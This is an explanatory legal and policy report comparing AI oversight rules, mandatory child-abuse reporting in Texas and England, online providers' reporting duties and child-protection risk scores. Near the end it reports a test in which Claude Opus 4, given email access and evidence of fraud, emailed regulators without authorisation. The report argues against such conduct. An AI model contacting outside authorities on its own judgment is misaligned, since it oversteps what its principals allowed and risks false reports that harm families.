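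The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A system already in use before that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A police force could therefore use an existing scoring tool for over three more years before Article 14 applied to it.

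### Whether child protection tools are on the list

Local authorities in the EU have built tools to predict child abuse and neglect. Fast Lappalainen's *Protecting Children from Maltreatment with the Help of Artificial Intelligence* describes one in Gladsaxe, Denmark, that was ready in 2018 and another that Norrtälje, Sweden, launched in 2020 to analyse warnings about children.

Annex III does not mention child protection, and the 2026 changes did not add it. Whether a tool is covered seems to depend on who uses it and for what:

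- **Police:** A tool that predicts which children will become victims of crime is covered. So is a system that ranks emergency calls, including calls about a child in danger.
- **Courts:** A tool that helps a judge to assess the facts in a care case is probably covered.
- **Family support:** A tool that decides which families qualify for essential public services is covered. The Service Desk also includes tools that set priorities for limited services, such as home care.
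- **Screening by social services:** A tool that decides which reports of abuse to investigate does not clearly fit any category. It does not assess whether anyone is eligible for a service, and social services are not normally a law enforcement authority.

AEQUITAS, a project on fairness in AI, considered this question for its own tool, which flags children at risk of neglect. Its *Introduction and background* concludes that the tool does not directly affect people in the areas that Annex III lists, and that any negative consequences for parents are likely to be justified if the tool is accurate and people use it responsibly. The first conclusion is a plausible reading of the list, but the second assumes accuracy and responsible use, which the duties for high-risk systems are meant to check.

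A score that helps decide who receives home care is high-risk, but one that helps decide whether social workers investigate a family may not be, which is hard to justify. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to the second score only if a court considered the decision solely automated.

The ban on crime prediction might apply instead, because child abuse is usually a crime and the ban is not limited to the police. But a tool that predicts neglect or removal from home does not necessarily predict a crime, so the ban may not cover it.

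### The US memorandum M-25-21

The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets rules for US federal agencies. Its main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil liberties or safety. The wording "a principal basis" allows for a decision to have more than one. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

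The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for certain decisions, including those on bail, pretrial detention and immigration detention. Child protection is not on this list, although the general definition of high-impact AI could cover it. States and counties run most child protection in the US, and the memorandum does not bind them.

For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system. But there are several ways around these duties:

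- An official can record in writing that a listed use does not meet the definition, and notify the agency's chief AI officer. The homeland security department, for example, has to classify its own detention tools.
- The chief AI officer can waive a duty that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power to other officials.
- Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people must be able to opt out.

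Agencies must generally publish summaries of these determinations and waivers, with reasons, so outsiders have something to challenge.

### When the human decides only on paper

Suppose a police force uses software to score detained teenagers, and an officer approves every result within seconds. The officer's approval has quite different effects under these rules:

| Rule | Does the officer's approval take the tool outside the rule? |
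|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (if it applied to the police) | Possibly, unless a court treats the score itself as the decision |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Possibly, with the same exception if courts follow *SCHUFA* |
| UK law since the 2025 Act | Not if the approval is a formality |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No, because the tool's purpose determines its classification |
| M-25-21 (if a US federal agency used the tool) | Not by itself, but the agency could argue that the score was only one factor among many |

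Under the first two rules, an authority benefits most from having a human who decides in name only, particularly if nobody investigates what happens in practice. M-25-21 rules out the simplest version of the argument, but an agency can still understate the score's influence in its records. The AI Act is the hardest to avoid in this way, but it does not cover some important uses, and its high-risk duties are not yet in force.

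### Do these rules legitimise bad tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that such requirements can do more harm than good. The first of his two criticisms is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections often make its results worse or less fair.

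The second is that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can defend a dubious tool by saying that a human has the final word, and then blame that human when something goes wrong. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then let the public review that justification.

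Courts and regulators can check whether the person really decides. The CJEU looked at what lenders did with scores, and the UK test counts human involvement only if it is meaningful. The ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, as SCL, a technology law society, reported in *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. Employers that rely on such decisions have to provide the legal safeguards, even if their procedures include human review.

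This reply answers part of the second criticism, because an agency can no longer rely on a signature alone, but it does not answer the first. A social worker who spends an hour on a family's file and has full authority to disagree would be meaningfully involved in law, but an inaccurate score could still mislead them and leave the family no better off.

The AI Act and M-25-21 go further and also regulate the tool's quality. M-25-21 requires testing before use, and the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be suitably accurate. But neither expressly requires an authority to show in advance that its own staff catch the tool's mistakes. Green's proposal would be especially useful for screening reports of abuse, where the AI Act may not apply and a wrongly closed report may never come before a judge.

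## Reporting suspected child abuse

Many adults who work with children have a legal duty to report suspected abuse. Legislators have to choose whether each of them must report personally or may leave it to a colleague, and Texas and England have made very different choices.

In Texas, each professional must personally report suspected abuse, and knowingly failing to do so is a crime. In England, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) will let a worker rely on a colleague's report. It sets no criminal penalty for failing to report, but it will punish people who stop others from reporting.

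The English duty is not yet in force. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026), a notice from the children's charity NSPCC. In a written parliamentary answer, *Offences against Children* (2026), the Home Office minister Sarah Jones expected the duty to start at least 12 months after that, which means late April 2027 at the earliest.

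| | Texas (professionals) | England (not yet in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Abuse or neglect | Child sex offences only |
| Trigger | Reasonable cause to believe | Reason to suspect, in five listed cases |
| Deadline | 24 hours | As soon as practicable |
| Recipient | State child protection department or, in some cases, police | Police or local authority |
| Can a colleague report instead? | No | Yes |
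| Penalty for not reporting | Misdemeanour, or felony if the professional meant to conceal the abuse | Possible ban from working with children; professional discipline |

### The Texas duty

Section 261.101 of the Texas Family Code, as reproduced on FindLaw, requires anyone with reasonable cause to believe that abuse or neglect has harmed a child to report it immediately. Professionals have a further duty to report by a fixed deadline. The section defines them as people who have direct contact with children in their normal work and who either hold a state licence or certificate or work for a facility that the state licenses, certifies or runs. They include teachers, nurses, doctors and juvenile detention officers. If a detained teenager tells an officer that someone has abused him, the officer therefore has the same duty to report it as a teacher would.

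The deadline is now 24 hours after the professional first has reasonable cause to believe that abuse has happened. It used to be 48 hours (Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis*, 2025), and older copies of the section still show that figure. The change took effect for the 2025–2026 school year.

Professionals "may not delegate to or rely on another person" to make this report. These are two separate prohibitions. A teacher who asks the principal to phone the hotline has delegated the report. A teacher who does nothing because the school nurse saw the same bruises has relied on the nurse. In both cases the teacher must still report personally, even if the authorities then receive several reports about one child.

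Under a state rule in Justia's *Texas Administrative Code*, a school's policy may not require staff to tell an administrator before they report suspected abuse. The Texas Education Agency (2024) has since moved the rule to another chapter. Many schools still want staff to inform a designated official, but ATPE's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements for Texas Educators*, advice from a teachers' association, warns that doing so does not replace the report to an outside authority. Telling the school district's own police does not replace it either. If the suspect is responsible for the child's care, as a parent is, the report must go to the Department of Family and Protective Services.

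Reporters must also identify themselves. The law, available on FindLaw, requires them to give their name and telephone number, the facts that led them to believe the child had suffered abuse, and the source of their information. The department does not accept anonymous reports, although the police may.

In Texas, a professional who knowingly fails to report commits a Class A misdemeanour, the highest grade of misdemeanour. The offence becomes a felony if the professional intended to conceal the abuse, according to FindLaw's *Failure to Report; Penalty*. The Texas Education Agency warns that teachers can also lose their certification.

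Texas has also made public schools liable. *Required Misconduct Reporting and Notices (SB 571) and Liability of Public Schools* (2025), a Texas Education Agency letter to school administrators, explains that a school may now owe a claimant up to $500,000 if an employee fails to report abuse and the school was grossly negligent, reckless or worse in hiring or supervising that employee. The school still can't make the report on a teacher's behalf.

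### The English duty

The English duty will apply to adults who do certain kinds of paid or unpaid work with children, such as teaching, healthcare and sports coaching. It covers only sexual offences, so a teacher who suspects that a parent is beating or starving a child would still follow the ordinary safeguarding guidance.

A worker has "reason to suspect" an offence in five cases and no others:

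- They witness the offence.
- A child tells them something that would make a reasonable person in the same kind of work suspect an offence.
- Someone tells them something that would make such a person suspect the speaker of an offence.
- They see an image or hear an audio recording that appears to show an offence taking place.
- They see an image that may be illegal to possess.

Under this list, for example, a sudden change in a child's behaviour does not trigger the duty, and neither does a mother's account of what her daughter told her about an uncle. The duty also has exceptions for some consensual activity between teenagers, and for some children who disclose their own harmful behaviour, so that they are not afraid to ask for help.

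The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) summarises the rule as one report per disclosed incident. For example, a new member of staff can pass a disclosure to the school's designated safeguarding lead, the person in charge of child protection, who then reports it. The UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025) to the bill add that the teacher's duty ends when the lead confirms that they have made the report.

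The Act is stricter than the summary. A teacher can wait for the lead only while they reasonably believe the lead will report, and for no more than seven days after first having reason to suspect an offence. If the lead has not confirmed a report by then, the teacher must make one. The teacher can therefore delegate the report but must check that it has been made. A worker may also delay for up to seven days if reporting would endanger a child's life or safety.

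That check matters because the child spoke to the teacher, not the lead, so on a literal reading of the five cases the lead may have no duty under the Act. If a busy lead forgets the matter and the teacher never asks, the teacher will go on believing that the lead is dealing with it, even though the teacher may be the only one with a legal duty to report.

A worker who breaches the duty does not commit a crime, but a professional regulator can consider the breach, and so can the Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the list of people banned from working with children.

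Obstruction, however, carries up to seven years in prison. The offence applies to anyone who knows that a person is under the duty and does something intended to prevent or deter them from complying. Someone has a defence if they only made representations about the timing of the report, in light of the best interests of a person they reasonably believed to be a child involved in the suspected offence (other than as the suspect). A head teacher who told a colleague to wait until after the school inspection would probably commit the offence, but one who suggested waiting until the evening, when the child would be safely at her grandmother's, probably would not.

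### Why make the duty personal?

The case for mandatory reporting in England came largely from the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, which ran for seven years and reported in October 2022. According to the government's factsheet, the inquiry heard from many victims who had told a responsible adult about the abuse, but nobody then informed the authorities. In some cases, abusers still had access to children even though senior leaders knew the children were at risk. People often failed to act because they put the reputation of a colleague or an institution first.

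If every report has to pass through the head teacher, one person with a reason to protect the school can stop them all. A personal duty to report removes that control, because every member of staff must report suspected abuse and needs no one's permission.

Similar concerns influenced the 2025 changes in Texas. According to the Senate Research Center, the bill's sponsors wanted the state to hear of alleged harm by school staff from the beginning instead of deferring to the school's own investigation. Principals now have 48 hours to tell the superintendent, who has another 48 hours to tell the state. These reports do not replace anyone's own report of abuse.

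A personal duty to report also addresses a more innocent failure, in which several staff notice that something is wrong and each assumes that another has reported it. Texas law does not let staff rely on that assumption. Under the English Act, they can rely on it for a week and are then expected to get confirmation that a report was made. This should work if staff know the rule and feel able to question a senior colleague.

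Texas seems to protect better against suppressed reports, because staff must report directly and a dishonest or forgetful manager can't block them. England relies more on deterring managers from blocking reports. Prosecutors there would have to prove what the manager knew and intended, and a manager who was just slow would not be guilty.

### Objections

The main objection to a strict personal duty is over-reporting. A professional who risks prosecution for silence, and has only 24 hours to decide, has good reason to report even a weak suspicion. Each report takes up an agency's time and may lead to an unjustified investigation of a family. The Texas rules allow for some over-reporting. For example, superintendents must now report an allegation against a staff member even if the school's own investigation disproves it.

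Over-reporting caused by these laws is hard to measure, because a rise in reports after a new duty begins could come from groundless suspicions or from real abuse that previously went unreported. It would be more useful to know how many of the extra reports investigators confirmed and whether the increase delayed other cases.

England's narrow list of triggers should limit over-reporting, but it also leaves out the teacher who has noticed every warning sign except a disclosure.

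The British government itself objected to criminal penalties. The duty will cover millions of people in England, many of them volunteers, such as parents who help with a sports team. The factsheet argues, without giving figures, that the threat of prosecution could create a "chilling effect", where people stop volunteering or avoid the professions for fear of making a mistake. It does not discuss volunteering in Texas, which might offer some evidence because it is a crime there for anyone, including a volunteer, to knowingly fail to report.

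The prediction is plausible, though a penalty limited to people who *knowingly* fail to report would not apply to most honest mistakes. A ban from working with children could also frighten volunteers. It would end a teacher's career but only a weekend coach's hobby, and the government sees this difference as an advantage because the penalty falls hardest on "the right cohorts".

The evidence that institutions kept silent is stronger than the evidence that penalties drive volunteers away. But most of the institutions the inquiry examined had no legal duty to report, so its findings support creating a duty without showing that a criminal penalty would work better than a ban.

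### A disclosure that only the software noticed

Suppose a teacher meets a 14-year-old pupil at 3 pm on Monday, and the school's AI note-taker records and transcribes the conversation. The girl says that her father touches her at night, but the teacher is looking for a form and does not register what she said. At 4 pm the software sends the teacher an email that flags and quotes the sentence. The teacher opens it at 9 am on Tuesday.

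Neither law mentions AI note-takers. Some answers follow directly from the wording, but others are inferences that a court might reject.

#### Who knows, and when does the clock start?

The software has no duty under either law. A Texas professional must be an "individual", and the English duty applies to "a person aged 18 or over". (Whether the company that supplies the software has to report is a separate question.)

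In Texas, the teacher very probably has reasonable cause on reading the girl's words, so the 24 hours start at 9 am on Tuesday at the latest. A prosecutor could argue that they started earlier, either when the email arrived or when the girl spoke. A teacher who missed the sentence would be hard to convict of "knowingly" failing to report it, but counting from the conversation is safer and would leave six hours.

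Anyone else who reads the flag has to consider whether they must also report. A school counsellor would have a separate 24-hour limit for reporting, and a technician who is not a professional would have to report immediately if the words gave reasonable cause.

In England, once the Act is in force, the answer depends on the five cases. The only one that fits is that a child has communicated something to the teacher. A software alert is not one of the five, and the audio recording doesn't fit any of them because it records the girl describing an offence, not the offence itself.

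It is unclear when the girl communicated the disclosure to the teacher. She may have done so on Monday, whether or not the teacher was listening, because the Act refers to what a reasonable person would suspect. Or she may have done so only when the teacher read her words. A deaf teacher who followed the meeting through live captions would certainly have received the disclosure from the girl, and reading the same captions the next morning does not seem very different. Either way, the teacher has a duty by 9 am on Tuesday.

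A safeguarding lead who received the same email would probably have no duty under the Act, because the girl was not speaking to the lead. The school would still expect the lead to act.

#### May the software file the report?

Texas prohibits professionals from relying on another "person", and the fact that software is not a person is a weak argument for automatic filing, because the professional still has to "make a report". The form has a place for the facts that caused the individual's belief, and under the Texas Legislature's chapter on child abuse investigations, a report should reflect "the reporter's belief". If the software files the report before anyone has read the transcript, nobody holds that belief yet.

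The software could reasonably fill in the names, addresses and quotation on the state's online form. The teacher should then check the draft against the recording, correct it and submit it.

In England, a worker may rely on a report by "another person", a phrase that does not describe software. A school might argue that it is itself a legal person and made the report through its software. Even so, the teacher's duty ends only if that other person tells the teacher that the report has been made. An automatic receipt may not be enough, so a message from the safeguarding lead would be safer.

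An automatic report sent too early might still protect the girl, since the authorities could act on it, but it might not fulfill the teacher's duty.

Automatic messages to parents are more dangerous. Texas schools must notify a parent within one school business day after an employee first suspects a crime against a pupil, but must not notify a parent they suspect of the abuse, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas School Leaders Guide to Child Abuse, Neglect, Misconduct, and Human Trafficking* (2026). A note-taker that emailed meeting summaries to both parents could warn the girl's father before anyone had reported him.

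#### What if the teacher dismisses the flag?

Software sometimes transcribes speech incorrectly, so a flag is not automatically reasonable cause. The teacher can play the recording and may find that the girl said something harmless. If the recording confirms the transcript, clicking "dismiss" does not end the teacher's duty to report in either place.

In Texas, the software's log would then be strong evidence that the teacher knew. A colleague who had seen the flag would have to judge it independently, because accepting the teacher's dismissal could mean relying on another person to report. The log could also make over-reporting worse, because some teachers will report every flag if a prosecutor might read the record of each one they dismiss.

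In England, the teacher could face a ban or professional discipline. A sincere belief that the girl was joking would not excuse the teacher if a reasonable teacher would have suspected an offence.

A head teacher who knew what the girl had said and pressed the teacher to dismiss the flag could go to prison for obstruction. It is less certain that deleting the email before the teacher opens it would be an offence, because the head must know that someone is already under a duty to report. Deleting it could be obstruction if the duty began when the girl spoke, but if the duty begins only when the teacher reads her words, the head has prevented it from arising and may not have committed the offence. A court would have good reason to prefer the first reading, but a school can reduce the risk now by sending each flag to two people and preventing either of them from deleting it.

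## Reports made by AI companies and AI systems

A child may tell a chatbot about abuse, and an adult may tell one about a plan to hurt somebody. Reporting laws generally apply to people in listed roles, such as teachers and nurses, and a chatbot has no such role. The company that runs the chatbot may have reporting duties, but they are narrower than a teacher's.

An employee who reads the conversation may also have a duty to report it. In Texas, the duty to report on reasonable cause applies to everyone, so a company's reviewer there would probably have it. If only software has processed the conversation, it is much harder to say who had reasonable cause. England's new duty probably won't cover reviewers, because checking chat logs is not normally work with children.

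### The federal duty on online providers

The main US rule for companies is section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*. It requires online providers to report apparent offences involving child sexual abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house. The *REPORT Act* (2024) added child sex trafficking and the enticement of children to the offences that providers must report. Providers may, but don't have to, report image offences that seem to be planned or imminent.

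*United States v. Johnson* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, shows how little of this process needs a person:

1. **Detection.** A trained Google worker looks at an image or video and classifies it as abuse material. Software turns the file into a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and looks for matches among users' uploads. Google does this voluntarily, because the law does not require providers to search for anything.
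2. **Human review.** Sometimes a worker checks the match before Google reports it. In Johnson's case nobody did.
3. **Report.** Google's system sent NCMEC nineteen reports, with the suspect files attached.
4. **Clearing house.** NCMEC's computers ran a preliminary investigation and forwarded the results to a police task force, again without human input.
5. **Police.** A detective in Washington opened three or four of about 220 files. He seems to have been the first person in the chain to look at any of them.

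A provider must report as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of the facts. Section 2258A does not specify whether a company has that knowledge when no employee has seen a match, but a company can avoid the question by reporting every match. The provider decides what to include in the report and must preserve the contents for a year. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for a repeat failure.

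The list of offences leaves a large gap. If the girl in the note-taker example had told a chatbot, rather than a teacher, about her father, section 2258A would probably not have required the company to report it unless the case also involved images, trafficking or enticement.

Companies can go further than the law requires. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, says it reports "child endangerment" as well as images. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, its experts review material only when a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, has flagged possible abuse. The experts therefore do not see abuse that the classifier misses.

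A large number of reports does not necessarily help the police. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, it received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which more than 1.5 million had some link to generative AI. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the AI-linked reports, and they contained no actionable information. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explains that they were automatic matches with known images in data that Amazon had collected to train its models. The images were of real victims, but the reports did not identify anyone for investigators to look for. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports actionable.

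### Why it matters whether a person has looked

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search someone's private files, but it does not restrict private companies. Under the "private search" doctrine, the police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they learn nothing significant that the private party had not already learned. Courts therefore have to decide what a company has "searched" when only its software has examined a file.

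In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a filter run by the internet company AOL stopped an email after matching one of its four images. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email and viewed all four. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC is a governmental entity, partly because it has law enforcement powers that private citizens lack, such as deliberately receiving and viewing images that would be illegal for an ordinary person to view. The court also held that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search. A human check at NCMEC can therefore need a warrant even when the same check at the company would not.

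In *United States v. Luke Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged four email attachments as matches, and nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them. A police officer opened them without a warrant, then used detailed descriptions of the images to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The Ninth Circuit held that the officer's first viewing was unlawful because he learned what the images showed, which was not in the automated report, and because no one before him had intruded on Wilson's privacy by looking at them. The court vacated the conviction, although a California state court had already upheld the same search.

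According to the D.C. Circuit, the Second and Fourth Circuits also require a warrant after an exact match, while the Fifth and Sixth do not. The Eleventh Circuit sided with the Fifth and Sixth in *United States v. Brillhart* in July 2026. The officer in that case knew that a Google employee had once reviewed a matching image from another user's file, and the court held that she learned nothing material by looking again. The Wisconsin State Public Defender reported in January 2026 that the state's highest court had taken a similar view of a video that Snapchat's software had flagged. The defendant asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that the justices were due to consider the request on 28 September.

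All of these cases involved software that recognises files a person has already classified. When a model classifies a new image or flags a conversation as describing abuse, no person has previously reviewed the material, so *Brillhart* gives the police much less support. The D.C. Circuit did not extend the doctrine even to matches with slightly altered videos, and left that question undecided.

Human review by the company therefore gives the police a firmer basis for acting quickly, but a case can still succeed without it. Johnson's conviction stood because the detective later relied in good faith on a judge's advice, and the San Diego task force that investigated Wilson now gets a warrant whenever the provider has not viewed the files. It seems reasonable for software to report hash matches and for a judge to decide whether the police may view the files.

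### When a company tells the police about a user

Threats of violence fall outside section 2258A, so companies largely set their own rules for reporting them. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for the "furtherance of violent activities", as the Associated Press reported in *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police, decided against it and banned the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in one of Canada's worst school shootings.

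*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account's activity. According to the report, some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided not to.

OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* gives the wording as "credible and imminent". The difference is substantial because a credible plan for an attack eight months away would meet the first threshold but not the second.

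After OpenAI banned the account, the user opened a second one, which OpenAI found only after the police had named the suspect, according to eWEEK. OpenAI then contacted the police itself, as the police confirmed to the Vancouver Sun (2026).

Later that month, OpenAI said it had changed its policy and would have sent the messages to the police under the new version, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026). OpenAI also said in a letter, quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*, that it would refer the account "if it were discovered today". OpenAI therefore gave opposite answers on the same evidence within a year, under a rule that it wrote and could change.

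It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the first answer was reasonable. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police would still have needed grounds to act.

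The software did detect the account, so the case is a weak argument for automatic reporting and a better one against letting a company's leaders alone decide whether to report. If the reviewers had had a personal duty to report, as Texas teachers do, those who wanted to call the police would not have needed permission. Such a duty would also lead to more reports about people who were only venting or writing fiction.

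### Making companies or chatbots mandated reporters

British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California on 21 September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), a briefing by the consultant Parminder Kumar Sharma, explains that the case depends on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company. The province's attorney general has also asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, as The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report* (2026). The request has not yet led to a bill.

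A legal duty to report would have to fall on the company, on named employees or on both, because prosecutors cannot charge a program and a licensing board cannot strike one off. Just adding "chatbot" to the list of mandated reporters would therefore not work. Section 2258A is an obvious model, since it already requires companies to report and fines them for wilfully failing to do so.

Lawmakers would also have to settle the harder question of what counts as a company's knowledge. If a company must report only what its employees have read, it has a reason to employ fewer reviewers. If every software flag counts, the company will probably forward all of them, much as Amazon did with its matches.

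The other is whether to require scanning. *Wilson* sets out the Supreme Court's older test of whether a private person acted as an "instrument or agent" of the state. A company that reads conversations because the law requires it looks much more like an agent than one that chooses to. US courts might then apply the Fourth Amendment to the scanning itself, and defendants could try to exclude the evidence it found. A duty to report what the company already knows avoids most of this risk, but does not address abuse that the company never notices.

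A workable duty might require the company to have a trained person review serious flags within a fixed time, and require that person to report any that meet a stated threshold. It could include an offence of obstruction like the one in English law, so that a manager who blocked a report would risk prosecution. The reviewer would need some protection from the pressure to report everything, such as a threshold higher than mere suspicion.

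### Should a model contact the authorities itself?

AI models that can send email or use a browser can report someone without going through the company. Anthropic described an example in the system card, or safety report, that it published for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Testers gave the model access to email in an invented drug company, told it to act boldly on its values and showed it evidence of falsified trial data. The model emailed US regulators. Anthropic warned that a model could make mistaken reports if users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

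Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the models should behave. It accepts that reporting severe wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation could be right in principle, once a model has exhausted the other options. But it tells Claude to rule this out for now, because the model's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Claude should still direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk.

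One argument for letting an AI model report abuse directly to the police is that a child may confide only in a chatbot and the company's classifier may miss it, leaving only the model able to report the abuse. But the model could report it to the company's staff, which would involve a person without giving the model the power to contact the police.

That answer fails if the person who receives the alert is the abuser. If the manager of a children's home uses an AI system to write up daily logs, and the logs suggest that he is hurting a resident, an alert to him could put the child in more danger. It would be safer to also send alerts to a person outside the home, such as someone at the local authority, and to arrange this before anyone starts using the system. The authority would then have agreed to receive such reports, so the model would not be deciding on its own to send them.

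The main argument against direct reporting is that it would produce too many false reports. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and in 100 of them a child reveals real abuse. A model that catches 90 of those and wrongly reports one in every 1,000 of the rest would send about 10,000 false reports a day, and fewer than one report in a hundred would be correct. These figures are invented, but abuse disclosures are bound to be a small share of all conversations, so even an accurate model could send more false reports than screeners can handle.

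A model is also easy to deceive. In a custody dispute, one parent could pose as the child and type an account of abuse by the other, or upload forged messages. A teacher who has known the child for months can compare the story with what they know, but a chatbot usually has only the text it receives. Someone who has learned which phrases trigger a report can also reuse them.

Finally, investigators need a reporter they can question. A model can reproduce the conversation, but its later explanation of why it made the report may not match what led to it. Nobody can discipline a model for malice or carelessness. If a company employee checks the conversation and signs the report, investigators have someone to question, and the family has someone to hold responsible if the report was reckless.

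For these reasons, a model should not yet decide by itself to report a family or a user. It can tell a child how to reach a helpline, send the conversation to a trained reviewer and draft the report. Exact matches with known abuse images are an exception, because a person has already judged the same file. Reviewers have to work fast, even at night, because a report sent the next morning does little to help a child in immediate danger.

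## Screening reports with a risk score

Child protection agencies receive far more reports than they can investigate. In the United States, they take about four million calls a year and investigate roughly half (Grimon and Mills, 2026, *Better Together?*). Staff have to decide quickly which ones to investigate. Transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, show that teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, and sometimes only one minute (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*).

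In that time the team reads the caller's account, looks up the family's earlier contact with the agency and any court records, and decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator. If the team screens it out, the family often never learns that anyone reported them. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless, intrusive investigation.

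### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It was the first automated predictive model to support child protection decisions, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. It works in four steps:

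1. A screener reads the report and the family's history, then runs the tool.
2. The tool collects county records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court and jail records and the child's birth record. Race is not an input.
3. A statistical model gives each item a weight and estimates, for each child, the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates.
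4. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

The screener sometimes sees a notice instead of a number. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, a "High Risk Protocol" notice appears, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves screening the report out. If the score is low and the household has no young children, a notice recommends closing the report, but the screener can send an investigator without anyone's approval. Reports between these extremes have no default decision.

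The tool affects only some reports, because Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse, whatever its score. Screeners decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect and made up 85% of the reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied.

The model predicts whether officials and a court will remove a child from home, not whether the child will be abused. Some children suffer serious abuse that nobody discovers, and courts may remove others who could have stayed at home safely. The developers chose removal because the alternatives seemed worse. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, as its Department of Human Services explained in *Summarizing Recent Research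 on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

### What a high score means

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 1,000 reports, and 100 of them end with a child being placed in care. A tool flags 200 of the reports as high risk, including 50 of those 100.

| | Child placed in care | Child not placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 750 | 800 |
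| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool misses half the placements, and only 25% of the reports it flags end in placement. The rate among the other reports is about 6%, so an agency that can visit only 200 families would do much better visiting the 200 flagged ones than 200 picked at random. But a worker who treated a flag as proof that a child needed to leave home would be wrong three times out of four.

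"Wrong" here means only that no placement followed. Some of the 150 families may have needed help and received it, and an investigation may have prevented a placement.

Real tools have similar limits. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 1 meant a predicted chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and the top score of 20 meant 48%, so even a child with the top score was slightly more likely to stay at home than not. If you picked one child whom a court later removed and one whom it did not, the model would give the first child the higher risk about 76% of the time.

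That model also did not use the new allegation and relied mainly on the family's history with the agency. It could therefore give a low score to a child with no history despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which Colorado law requires the agency to investigate. It could also give a high score to a child with a long history when the new allegation, even if true, would not legally count as abuse or neglect.

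### Two randomised trials

Grimon and Mills ran their trial for 17 months from November 2020, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. They randomly assigned households so that screening teams could see the score for some families but not others. Teams did not have to look at the score, but did so in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

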